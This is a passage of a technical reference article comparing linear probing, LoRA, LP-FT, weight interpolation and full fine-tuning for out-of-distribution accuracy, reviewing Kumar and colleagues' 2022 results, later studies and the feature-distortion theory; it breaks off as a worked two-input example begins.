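# When preserving pretrained features hurts out-of-distribution performance

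## What does it mean to preserve pretrained features, and what would it mean for that to hurt?

Pretraining means training a neural network on a large, general body of data before adapting it to a particular task. A developer who wants a classifier for X-rays or legal documents will usually take a pretrained network and train it further on a smaller set of labelled examples, which tends to give higher accuracy than training from scratch. The developer can leave nearly all of the network unchanged and train only a small final part, or retrain all of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Since 2022 the usual advice has been to change little if the model will be used on data unlike its training examples, but in some settings the fully retrained network does better on such data.

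*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for models that face changing data, includes a task based on the Functional Map of the World (FMoW) dataset. A model must assign a satellite image to one of 62 categories of building or land use, such as a hospital or a road bridge. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) adapted this task to test models on regions they weren't trained on. They trained on about 20,000 images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe.

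A network for this task has two parts. The feature extractor, or backbone, turns an image x into a vector of numbers g(x), the image's features. The head, a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per category, and the model predicts the category with the highest score. The model is f(x) = vᵀg(x), where v is the head's weights. Pretraining supplies g but does not normally supply a head for 62 kinds of land use, so the developer has to add one.

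New test images from North America are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the same distribution as the task's training data. The African images are out-of-distribution (OOD). Both terms are defined only by the task's labelled training data. Kumar and colleagues used a backbone pretrained on unlabelled FMoW images and still counted African scenes as OOD, whether or not pretraining had included similar scenes.

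Africa is a natural region to worry about because models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) generally had their lowest accuracy there, even with training images from the whole world. Continents also vary so much internally that *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the same dataset by country. A single accuracy figure for Africa therefore averages over several different shifts.

### From frozen to fully retrained

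The most conservative choice is to train nothing. This zero-shot use requires a model that already connects images with words, and CLIP is the standard example. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns images into vectors and another does the same for texts. Training pushes the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify satellite images, a user writes a caption for each category, such as "a satellite photo of a hospital", and the text encoder converts the captions into vectors that serve as the head. Zero-shot accuracy is the model's accuracy when used this way, with no training on the task's data. It depends on both the captions and the image features, so a low score can come from either one.

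Linear probing (LP) freezes the backbone and trains the head on the labelled examples, so every image keeps exactly the same features. Zero-shot use and linear probing are the only methods that literally preserve the features. The other methods all let the features change, and they differ in what limits that change.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), the best known of the small add-ons, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B has r columns and A has r rows, with r far smaller than the dimensions of W₀. For the language model GPT-3, the trainable part can be as small as 0.01% of the weights. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network. Adapters, which insert small trainable layers between the frozen ones, and prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors at the start of the input, also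 keep the number of trained parameters small.

All of these methods freeze the old weights, but the features still change, because a LoRA layer outputs W₀x plus BAx. Training few parameters doesn't guarantee a small change either. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA often introduces "intruder dimensions", prominent directions in the adapted weight matrices that don't resemble any in the pretrained ones. Wang, Gu and Huang (2025) designed a stricter add-on, *VeFA*, to avoid them. It only rescales each input to a frozen layer, which keeps the layer's output within the space that W₀ already spans. By contrast, Hu and colleagues note that LoRA is roughly as flexible as retraining everything when it is applied to all weight matrices with r raised to the full rank of W₀.

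LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) first trains a head on frozen features, then trains all the weights, starting from that head. The second stage changes the pretrained features less than ordinary fine-tuning does because the head already fits the data, so there is less error to correct by changing the backbone. On the satellite task, Kumar and colleagues found that the features of North American images moved less than an eighth as far under LP-FT as under ordinary fine-tuning.

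A related family of methods trains all the weights but penalizes drift from the pretrained model. The training objective becomes the task loss plus λR, where R measures the drift and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, sort these methods by whether R compares the two models' weights, features or output scores. They also found that such penalties do not improve OOD accuracy for every version of CLIP. They proposed another penalty, on changes in the model's predictions for artificially altered images, so they still aimed to stay close to the pretrained model, but in a different way.

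Weight interpolation restrains the model after training instead of during it. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call their version WiSE-FT. They fine-tune a zero-shot model in the ordinary way and then average the weights from before and after:

(1−α)θ₀ + αθ₁

Here θ₀ is the weights of the zero-shot model, including its caption-based head, and θ₁ is the fine-tuned weights. Setting α to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the target. Averaging the weights works here because fine-tuning started from θ₀. Averaging two networks that started from different random weights normally produces a useless network.

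Full fine-tuning (FT) trains the whole backbone together with the head, using the pretrained weights only as the starting point.

This order reflects common practice and is not a strict scale. LoRA with a high rank may well move the features further than full fine-tuning with a very small learning rate (the size of each training step), and WiSE-FT covers the range from zero-shot to fully fine-tuned as α grows. Below, "feature-preserving method" means any method that freezes the features or limits how far they move.

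### Two distances that are easy to confuse

"Distribution shift" can refer to two gaps. Domain distance is the gap between the pretraining data and the task's data, both ID and OOD. ID-OOD shift is the gap between the task's training data and the data the model is later tested on. The satellite task can illustrate every combination of the two. The rows of the table differ only in the pretraining, and the columns differ only in the test images.

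| | Small ID-OOD shift | Large ID-OOD shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Small domain distance** | Pretrained on satellite images; trained on North America; tested on North America one year later | Pretrained on satellite images; trained on North America; tested on Africa |
| **Large domain distance** | Pretrained on everyday photographs; trained on North America; tested on North America one year later | Pretrained on everyday photographs; trained on North America; tested on Africa |

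The confusion matters most in the right-hand column, where both cells have the same training and test images and therefore the same ID-OOD shift. Kumar and colleagues deliberately worked in the upper cell, choosing a backbone pretrained on satellite images because their argument needs good features. They expected that full fine-tuning might do better with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million ordinary photographs in 1,000 categories, but they didn't measure this. Still, their expectation shows that a result about large ID-OOD shifts need not carry over from one row to the other.

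Domain distance matters for text too. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compares the usual recipe, general pretraining followed by fine-tuning on specialised text, with one that mixes some of the specialised text into pretraining. Mixing it in helped most where the general corpus contained little of the target domain. On domains far from web text, a one-billion-parameter model pretrained with the mixture outperformed a three-billion-parameter model pretrained without it. This approach reduces the domain distance itself, but it isn't available to someone who downloads a finished model.

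The table leaves out the case where a backbone's pretraining data included many North American satellite images but no African ones, which would make the domain distance small for the ID data and large for the OOD data. Kumar and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming that the pretrained features suit both ID and OOD data, as they might if pretraining covered both.

### What counts as hurting

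Preserving the features hurts when full fine-tuning scores higher than the feature-preserving method on the same OOD test set:

OOD accuracy (full fine-tuning) > OOD accuracy (feature-preserving method)

Both methods must start from the same pretrained network and use the same labelled training data. The criterion compares two ways of adapting a model, rather than the model before and after adaptation. Linear probing could raise accuracy on African images far above the zero-shot level and still hurt in this sense if full fine-tuning raised it further.

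Whether preserving features hurts also depends on how they are preserved. CIFAR-10.1 is a re-collected test set for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and differs from it only slightly. Kumar and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10.1, linear probing, which freezes the features, did worse than full fine-tuning, while LP-FT, which only restrains how much they change, did better than both.

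The OOD accuracy of full fine-tuning depends on its hyperparameters. When Wortsman and colleagues changed the learning rate tenfold, ImageNet accuracy moved by 0.3 percentage points and accuracy on shifted data by as much as 8. A developer who has only ID data for choosing the learning rate can hardly detect the OOD difference. Small gaps between methods are therefore suspect unless the experimenters tuned both methods with equal care and chose the settings without looking at the OOD data.

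Preserving pretrained features can lower in-distribution (ID) accuracy without hurting by the criterion above. On the satellite task of Kumar and colleagues, full fine-tuning reached 56.5% on the ID North American images, and linear probing, which preserves the features, reached 49.1%. On the out-of-distribution African and European images, linear probing did better, with 36.6% against 32.0% for full fine-tuning.

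Forgetting is also distinct from a loss of OOD accuracy, though the literature often conflates the two. In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023) measure forgetting separately. They fine-tune CLIP on one dataset, then train a new linear probe on a different dataset and compare its accuracy with that of a probe on the original backbone. After fine-tuning on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten landscape categories, probe accuracy was almost always lower than before on the other datasets, which included car models, textures and handwritten digits. OOD accuracy concerns the same task and categories under changed conditions. Fine-tuning on satellite images could make a model much worse at recognizing car models but better at classifying satellite images of Africa. Forgetting would then be severe, but preserving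 the pretrained features would still hurt OOD accuracy.

Papers use inconsistent terms for forgetting and loss of OOD accuracy. Wang and colleagues call a fine-tuned model robust if its accuracy on other downstream datasets stays close to the zero-shot level, which is a measure of forgetting. In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "catastrophic forgetting" to mean the loss of OOD accuracy. Evidence about one can therefore easily be mistaken for evidence about the other. For example, *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning after training on one task, but that doesn't show which method would do better on Africa.

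### The advice and its condition

Preservation became the standard advice after two sets of experiments. Wortsman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted versions of the test from 73.4% to 68.6%. Interpolating equally between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights (α = 0.5) raised these figures to 86.8% and 76.9%. Kumar and colleagues then reported that full fine-tuning averaged 7 points below linear probing on ten OOD test sets, and offered a theory that attributes the gap to distortion of the pretrained features.

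Kumar and colleagues limited their claim to cases where the ID-OOD shift is large and the pretrained features are good. "Good" means, roughly, that a single linear head on those features could make accurate predictions for both North American and African images. Others who repeat the finding tend to omit the condition on the features. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, for instance, open by stating that mainstream fine-tuning often degrades OOD robustness, and do not mention the quality of the features. The omission matters little for CLIP and ImageNet, since CLIP's features suit photographs of common objects well. It matters more when a backbone pretrained on such photographs is used on satellite images, because its features may not be good for them.

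## On which shifts did freezing the features help, and on which did it lose?

Most of the 2022 experiments by Kumar and colleagues met their two conditions, a large ID-OOD shift and good pretrained features, and in these linear probing usually performed better out of distribution than full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning performed better in the few experiments where one of the conditions failed.

### The ten test sets

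The ten OOD test sets belong to six training sets. Models trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on CIFAR-10.1 and on STL, a separate collection of photographs that shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Living-17 and Entity-30 split ImageNet categories into subtypes, so a model learns "bear" from black bears and sloth bears and is then tested on brown bears and polar bears. For DomainNet, the models trained on sketches of 40 kinds of object and were tested on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds.

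Four of the test sets were for models trained on ImageNet. ImageNetV2 is a newly collected version of the original test set, ImageNet-R contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier network misclassified. The tenth test set was the African and European part of the satellite task.

Kumar and colleagues used different backbones for different tasks. For CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30, they used a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs with MoCo-v2. MoCo trains a network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. For DomainNet they used CLIP's ResNet-50, and for ImageNet they used CLIP's ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and the largest CLIP model they could download at the time.

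For full fine-tuning, they tried six learning rates and ran each three times. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point by accuracy on held-out ID images. For linear probing, they trained a logistic regression on the frozen features and chose its regularization strength the same way. Because ImageNet is much larger, they tried only three learning rates for each method there and ran each once. They used no OOD images to make any of these choices.

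Full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy in-distribution (ID), compared with 82.9% for linear probing. Linear probing did better out-of-distribution (OOD), averaging 66.2% compared with 59.3% for full fine-tuning. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent for every test set except the satellite one.

| Training set → test set | Backbone | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Lead of linear probing |
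|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 92.3 | 82.7 | −9.6 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 71.5 | 69.7 | −1.8 |
| Entity-30, new subtypes | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 60.7 | 63.2 | +2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 82.4 | 85.1 | +2.7 |
| Living-17, new subtypes | MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 77.8 | 82.2 | +4.4 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-Sketch | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 40.5 | 46.4 | +5.9 |
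| ImageNet → ImageNet-A | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 27.8 | 45.7 | +17.9 |
| ImageNet → ImageNet-R | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.4 | 70.6 | +18.2 |
| DomainNet, sketches → other styles | CLIP ResNet-50 | 55.5 | 79.7 | +24.2 |

Most of linear probing's average lead comes from DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Without them, the lead shrinks from 6.9 points to 1.2. All three results come from CLIP backbones. On the four test sets with the MoCo-v2 backbone, linear probing's loss on CIFAR-10.1 cancels its gains on the other three, so its average lead is zero. But the comparisons also differ in their data, so CLIP may not be the reason for the large leads.

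On DomainNet, full fine-tuning did worse than freezing the features both ID and OOD. It scored 84.5% on new sketches, against 89.4% with frozen features, and DomainNet was the only one of the six training sets where it lost ID. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small. Fine-tuning also moved the sketch features more than 40 times as far as it moved the ID features on any other dataset they measured, although distances in different backbones' feature spaces aren't strictly comparable. LP-FT started from the same backbone, moved the features about a thousandth as far, and reached 80.7% OOD.

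LP-FT had the best averages, with 85.7% ID and 68.9% OOD. It reached 90.7% on STL, well above both other methods. It fell 0.9 points short of linear probing on Entity-30, a difference within the margin of error. It matched or beat full fine-tuning on all ten test sets, including the two where linear probing lost. The 2022 results therefore give more consistent support for limiting how far the features move than for freezing them.

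### Shifts too small for freezing to pay

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets whose makers tried to reproduce the original data. When the shift is this small, a method's OOD accuracy depends mostly on how well it fits the task, and full fine-tuning fits better. Its lead barely changed from ImageNet (2.0 points) to ImageNetV2 (1.8), but grew from 5.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 9.6 on CIFAR-10.1.

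Wortsman and colleagues independently found the same exception with a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14. Full fine-tuning beat a linear classifier on frozen features on ImageNetV2, 76.8% to 75.8%. The linear classifier won on their other four shifted test sets, by 10.7 points on ImageNet-A, 5.5 on ImageNet-R, 3.9 on ObjectNet (household objects in varied scenes) and 0.8 on ImageNet-Sketch.

### One experiment with weaker features

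To test the condition on feature quality, Kumar and colleagues repeated Living-17 with a checkpoint from MoCo-v1, the predecessor of MoCo-v2, whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% lower. With this checkpoint, full fine-tuning beat linear probing both OOD (71% to 66%) and ID (96% to 92%). Switching to MoCo-v2 raised linear probing's OOD accuracy by 16 points and full fine-tuning's by only 7. That fits the theory, because only full fine-tuning can repair poor features.

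The evidence for such an important condition is thin, since it comes from one dataset and one weaker checkpoint. The experiment is also of little use for judging the effect of domain distance. Living-17 consists of ImageNet images, and MoCo had trained on unlabelled ImageNet photographs, so the subject matter was familiar and only the quality of the features differed. The experiment did not test a strong backbone on an unfamiliar domain.

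Kumar and colleagues also ran Living-17 with two CLIP backbones. Together, the four results give a rough picture of how the comparison changes with the backbone. The figures are OOD accuracy in percent, sorted by linear probing's score.

| Backbone | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1 | 66 | 71 | not reported |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 77.0 |
| MoCo-v2 ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 82.6 |
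| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87.6 | 81.5 | 86.1 |

Kumar and colleagues concluded that linear probing's lead over full fine-tuning grows as pretrained features improve, but these four backbones don't fit that pattern neatly. The lead was largest, at 11.3 points, for CLIP's ResNet-50, even though its frozen features did worse than MoCo-v2's. The lead was this large because full fine-tuning did so poorly with this backbone, falling below its own result with MoCo-v1. Linear probing can thus win by a wide margin because full fine-tuning works badly on a backbone, even if the backbone's features are only moderately good for the task. LP-FT also finished slightly behind linear probing on both CLIP backbones, so even in 2022 it did not always beat freezing.

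On Living-17, three milder restraints each closed part of the gap between full fine-tuning and linear probing. With the MoCo-v2 backbone, full fine-tuning reached 77.7% OOD accuracy. Using a tenfold higher learning rate for the head gave 80.4%, and penalizing the weights' distance from their pretrained values gave 80.0%. Side-tuning, which freezes the backbone and trains a second network beside it, gave 81.0%.

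### How much of the gap came from the way of fine-tuning?

Full fine-tuning has many more settings to get wrong than linear probing, so poor settings could produce a gap that looks like an effect of changing the features. Kumar and colleagues checked this by choosing both methods' settings by OOD accuracy and stopping full fine-tuning at its best OOD point. OOD accuracy rose to 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 67.1% for linear probing, so linear probing's lead shrank by only about a point. The lead nearly vanished on STL, grew to five points on Entity-30, and turned into a loss on the satellite task.

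This check covers only the settings Kumar and colleagues tried. On ImageNet, choosing settings by OOD accuracy changed none of the four figures for full fine-tuning, but there were only three learning rates to choose from. They reported that the ImageNet comparison was not very sensitive to the learning rate. They also ruled out random cropping and flipping of the training images, which they had used for full fine-tuning but not for linear probing, as an explanation. Without it, full fine-tuning did worse both ID and OOD.

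Wortsman and colleagues found much more sensitivity in the same CLIP ViT-B/16, where a tenfold change in learning rate had moved accuracy on shifted data by up to 8 points. Raising the rate from a very small value to a moderate one improved ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 8. A developer who tunes on ID data alone will thus tend to pick settings that harm OOD accuracy. This is a disadvantage of full fine-tuning in practice, but it comes from how people tune the settings, not necessarily from retraining the features.

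The starting head may also matter. Kumar and colleagues began full fine-tuning with a random head, while Wortsman and colleagues began with CLIP's caption-based one. On the four ImageNet test sets that both groups used, linear probing beat full fine-tuning by an average of 10 points in the first study and 4 in the second. The second study also used a larger backbone, so the head can't account for the whole difference, but the result is consistent with the reasoning behind LP-FT.

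The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, had an even larger effect. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) fully fine-tuned seven pretrained models on five shift benchmarks. They compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies one learning rate to all weights, with AdamW, which scales down the steps for weights whose gradients are consistently large. In vision transformers and in ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network, the first layer had far larger gradients than the rest, so SGD changed it too much. To test this explanation, they froze the first layer, which has less than 1% of the weights, and trained everything else with SGD.

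The table shows the OOD results in percent for CLIP ViT-B/16 on three of the benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the background matches the type of bird in most training images but not in the OOD test images. The DomainNet test here uses only photographs.

| Way of fine-tuning | Living-17 | Waterbirds | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 80.0 | 62.5 | 72.8 |
| AdamW | 82.8 | 71.9 | 89.2 |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 83.2 | 73.7 | 88.2 |
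| SGD without momentum, first layer frozen | 83.1 | 80.4 | 89.0 |

Averaged over all five benchmarks, replacing SGD with AdamW raised this model's OOD accuracy from 67.9% to 76.0%, while ID accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. The 8.1-point OOD gain is larger than linear probing's average lead in the ten-shift study. SGD's results on DomainNet also varied widely, with a 90% confidence interval of ±18 points, compared with ±1.1 for AdamW. With the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, AdamW raised DomainNet accuracy from 60.8% to 93.8%.

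Kumar, Shen and colleagues did not run linear probing, so their figures don't show how much of its lead would survive better fine-tuning. On Living-17, however, their results can be compared directly with those of the earlier study, which used the same backbone. Linear probing reached 87.6% in that study, while the best of the four methods above reached 83.2%, so better fine-tuning removed about a quarter of the original 6.1-point gap. Two of the improved recipes also preserve a small part of the pretrained network. This suggests that the first layer needs more protection than the others, which is a narrower claim than that all the features need it.

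Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion about optimizers. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained models on DomainNet and four other shift datasets, and SGD with momentum consistently beat adaptive optimizers OOD, even for vision transformers. The conflict is smaller than it looks because their main experiments used models pretrained on ImageNet and its larger versions. For the five such models in the other study, AdamW's average OOD advantage over SGD ranged from only −0.2 to 2.5 points, compared with 8.1 and 15.4 points for the two CLIP models. The ten-shift study also found linear probing's largest leads with CLIP backbones, so poor fine-tuning is a more plausible explanation for those leads than for the others.

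Naganuma and colleagues also found that the choice of backbone mattered more than the training algorithm on OfficeHome, a set of everyday objects in four visual styles. The best specialised algorithm raised a ResNet-50's OOD accuracy from 62.7% to 64.7%, while a larger vision transformer with more pretraining data reached 87.4% with ordinary training. A developer who can choose the backbone may gain far more from that choice than from deciding whether to freeze it.

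### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments confirm that limiting changes to the features usually improves OOD performance. Results for freezing are much more mixed, and in some experiments full fine-tuning outperforms it on large shifts too.

The ImageNet result has changed most. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from *StarFT* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) for full fine-tuning of the same CLIP ViT-B/16. The fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy is 81.3%, close to the 81.7% reported in 2022. Its average accuracy on the four shifted test sets is 59.1%, compared with 48.1% for full fine-tuning in 2022 and 58.1% for linear probing.

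| Test set | Full fine-tuning, 2022 | Linear probing, 2022 | Full fine-tuning, newer figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 44.5 |

This comparison uses results from different papers, and a newer recipe might improve linear probing too. But the newer fine-tuning recipe raised OOD accuracy by 11 points without raising ID accuracy, so most of the 2022 gap on these test sets came from how the researchers had fine-tuned the model, a problem that ID accuracy could not have revealed.

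Limiting changes to the features still helped under the newer recipe. When Morelli and colleagues added a simple penalty on changes to the image features, the average on the four shifted sets rose from 59.1% to 64.5%. Their own method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the features into many directions, only a few of which are active for any image. The method discourages fine-tuning from activating directions that were inactive for that image in the original model. It reached 64.6%, so nearly all the benefit came from limiting the change at all. The simple penalty also beat full fine-tuning on ImageNetV2, by 73.9% to 71.7%, so limiting changes to this model's features helped even where the small ID-OOD shift was a reason not to freeze them.

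On DomainNet, where linear probing had its largest lead in 2022, full fine-tuning has since done clearly better. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, trained a vision transformer on one of six visual styles at a time and tested it on the others. Linear probing did worst of seven methods, at 61% OOD, and full fine-tuning did best, at 73%. LoRA and four other methods that train few parameters came close to full fine-tuning. These figures are peaks during training, so the stopping point was in effect chosen on OOD data. That probably favours full fine-tuning, but in the ten-shift study full fine-tuning gained only 2 points on average from such a choice, far less than the 12-point gap here.

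The backbone is a more likely reason for the reversal. Li and colleagues used one pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a labelled collection of 14 million images, while the 2022 study used CLIP. Kumar and colleagues chose CLIP for DomainNet because it had been trained on many sketch-like images, and they warned that linear probing might not perform best with ImageNet features. The 2025 result supports that warning and adds some support to the limited MoCo-v1 evidence. However, it comes from a different version of DomainNet with more visual styles, so the backbone was not the only change.

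Freezing also lost on visual question answering, where a model answers a written question about an image. *FRAMES-VQA* (2025) compares methods on PaliGemma-3B, which combines an image encoder with a language model. Full fine-tuning averaged 49.3% OOD, linear probing 47.8% and LP-FT 45.1%. Linear probing's deficit was 1.1 points on the nearer test sets and 2.4 on the farther ones, although the theory suggests it should shrink as the shift grows. LP-FT also failed to repeat its strong results from 2022. On LLaVA-7B, adapted through LoRA, it scored 21.6% OOD against 49.6% for ordinary LoRA training, but it did poorly ID as well, so its training may have failed. The best results on PaliGemma, 53.7% and 53.4%, came from two methods that retrain the model but limit how far its weights drift.

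Experiments with DINOv3, a recent vision backbone pretrained without labels, look more like the pattern of 2022, when freezing lost a little ID performance but gained more OOD. *The Constant Eye* (2026) tests driving planners, which turn camera images into a path for the car, rather than classifiers. On the standard test, the driving score was 86.4 with a frozen backbone and 86.8 with a retrained one. When the appearance of the scenes changed, the frozen version scored 84.5 and the retrained one 79.9.

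LoRA also beat full fine-tuning at every backbone size in *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026). The models had to find manipulated regions in images from datasets they had not been trained on. Full fine-tuning trailed the best LoRA model by only 2.1 points on F1, which penalizes both missed regions and false alarms, when the training set was large and drawn from several sources, but its performance collapsed when training data was scarce. Limiting changes to the pretrained weights may therefore help more when there is less labelled data, since a model with few examples can more easily fit their accidental details.

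Even strong current features, such as those of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 (a newer image-text model in the style of CLIP), can be improved for a new domain. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) continues training these backbones on images from the new domain without class labels, then fits a head on the adapted features. With SigLIP 2, this beat the original frozen features on all four datasets, and using metadata about the images improved the results further. The extra training uses information that linear probing never receives, so these gains don't show that full fine-tuning is better on equal terms.

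## Why can frozen features extrapolate worse than retrained ones?

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing out of distribution in the MoCo-v1 experiment and in a later one on DomainNet with an ImageNet backbone. A model simple enough to solve on paper shows how this can happen. Linear probing can only rescale and recombine the frozen features, so when it scales them to fit the training data, it also scales their errors on other inputs. Full fine-tuning can fit the training data by changing the features instead, and may carry over less of that error. Kumar and colleagues built the model to show that full fine-tuning can damage good features, but it supports both conclusions.

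### What fine-tuning can and cannot change

In the model, a matrix B takes the place of the deep backbone:

f(x) = vᵀBx

An input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix B turns it into k features, and the head v combines them into one prediction. Multiplying the two layers gives a weight vector w = Bᵀv, so the model predicts wᵀx. The labels contain no noise and have the same form, with ideal features B\*, an ideal head v\* and true weights w\* = B\*ᵀv\*.

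The training inputs vary only within an m-dimensional subspace S, where m is smaller than d. Kumar and colleagues suggest d = 10,000, k = 100 and m = 5,000 as plausible sizes. In this model, a large ID-OOD shift means the OOD inputs also vary in directions outside S. For the satellite task, such a direction might correspond to a roofing material common in Africa but absent from the North American images.

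Fine-tuning reduces the squared error on the training data. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs and Y holds their labels, the gradient with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

The gradient's last factor is X, so each of its rows is a weighted sum of training inputs. If an input u is orthogonal to all of them, then Xu = 0 and training never changes Bu. The prediction for u still changes because the head changes.

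The argument behind feature distortion is that the head and the features can't change independently, because vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its initial value throughout training. If the head grows, the features must also grow along the training directions. Suppose fine-tuning starts with good features and a poor head. To predict correctly outside S, where the features haven't changed, the head would have to reach v\*. But moving it there changes the features inside S, so v\* no longer fits them. The model must therefore make errors either inside S or outside it.

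Real networks show a much weaker form of this effect. On Living-17, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by 0.0188 on average and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference is well above the margin of error of 0.0001, but the ID features moved only 13% more, whereas the linear model predicts no movement at all outside S. Presumably few test images lie wholly outside S, since a brown bear, for example, looks similar to the black bears in the training set.

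### How strong is the guarantee?

The main theorem of Kumar and colleagues gives a lower bound on the OOD error of full fine-tuning, where L is the mean squared error on OOD data:

√L ≥ √σ_min(Σ) · [ (cos θ_out / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

The factor σ_min(Σ) measures how much the OOD inputs vary in the direction where they vary least. ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weight vector.

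The feature error ε is the distance between the pretrained features B₀ and the ideal features B\*, after rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible. Rotation doesn't matter because a head can undo it. If ε is 0, some head on the pretrained features gives the right output for every input. Completely unrelated features have an ε of √2, or about 1.4.

The head alignment error φ measures how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal one:

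φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²|

A head that starts at zero has φ = ‖w\*‖², and a random head is almost certainly misaligned too. LP-FT helps by starting from a better head. Kumar and colleagues prove that LP-FT has no OOD error when the features are perfect, but they could not prove a corresponding result for imperfect features.

The angle θ_out is the largest angle between the subspace of directions to which the pretrained features respond and the subspace of directions missing from the training data. When its cosine is large, every feature responds substantially to directions that fine-tuning cannot correct. When the cosine is zero, some combination of features responds only to directions inside S, and the bound is uninformative. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that the smallest angle could replace the largest, which would extend the proof of errors from some missing directions to all of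 them.

The bound holds at every moment of training, so stopping early doesn't avoid it. For linear probing, Kumar and colleagues derive an upper bound instead. For OOD inputs of unit scale it is

√L ≤ (c / cos θ_in)² · ε · ‖w\*‖

Here θ_in is the largest angle between the features' directions and S, and c depends on the training data and the desired confidence. As ε approaches zero, linear probing's error also approaches zero while full fine-tuning's error stays positive, so linear probing has the lower error if the features are good enough.

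An appendix states how good they must be when the training inputs follow a normal distribution within S. With probability at least 1 − δ, linear probing has the lower OOD error if

ε < C · cos θ_out · (cos θ_in)² · δ² / (√k · log(n/δ))

where n is the number of training examples, at least 5m, and the angles now refer to the ideal features. The paper gives no value for the constant C. If C is 1, this reference's own calculation puts the threshold near 0.00002 for the sizes above, with 25,000 examples, a randomly placed S and δ = 10%. Linear probing may well win far above that threshold, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary. But no real backbone is likely to meet it, and nobody could check, because the ideal features of a real task are unknown.

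### What the theorem leaves open

The lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning has a minus sign in front of ε, the error in the pretrained features, so the bound guarantees less error as the features get worse. If ε is large enough, the bound is negative and therefore trivial. Kumar and colleagues would have preferred a plus sign, but they could not prove such a bound because the error in the pretrained features and the error that fine-tuning adds might cancel out. They consider this very unlikely but leave the proof to future work.

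The theorem therefore covers only good features. It doesn't prove that full fine-tuning does better OOD when features are poor, although people often cite the paper for that claim too. For imperfect features, the paper proves that full fine-tuning does better in-distribution, because it can fit every training example by adjusting the features, while no head on the frozen features can fit them all. This holds when m is larger than k and under mild conditions on the angles.

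The same proof implies something about OOD data that the paper does not state. Once full fine-tuning fits at least m training examples exactly, it predicts correctly on every input in S, from any distribution, while linear probing on imperfect features still gets some of them wrong. Full fine-tuning therefore does better when OOD inputs stay within S and only mix familiar directions in new proportions. This is consistent with it outperforming linear probing on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2. The hard case is a shift that introduces new directions when the pretrained features are imperfect.

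### An example with two inputs

The following calculation for that hard case is original to this reference. It uses Kumar and colleagues' model with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and a single feature.

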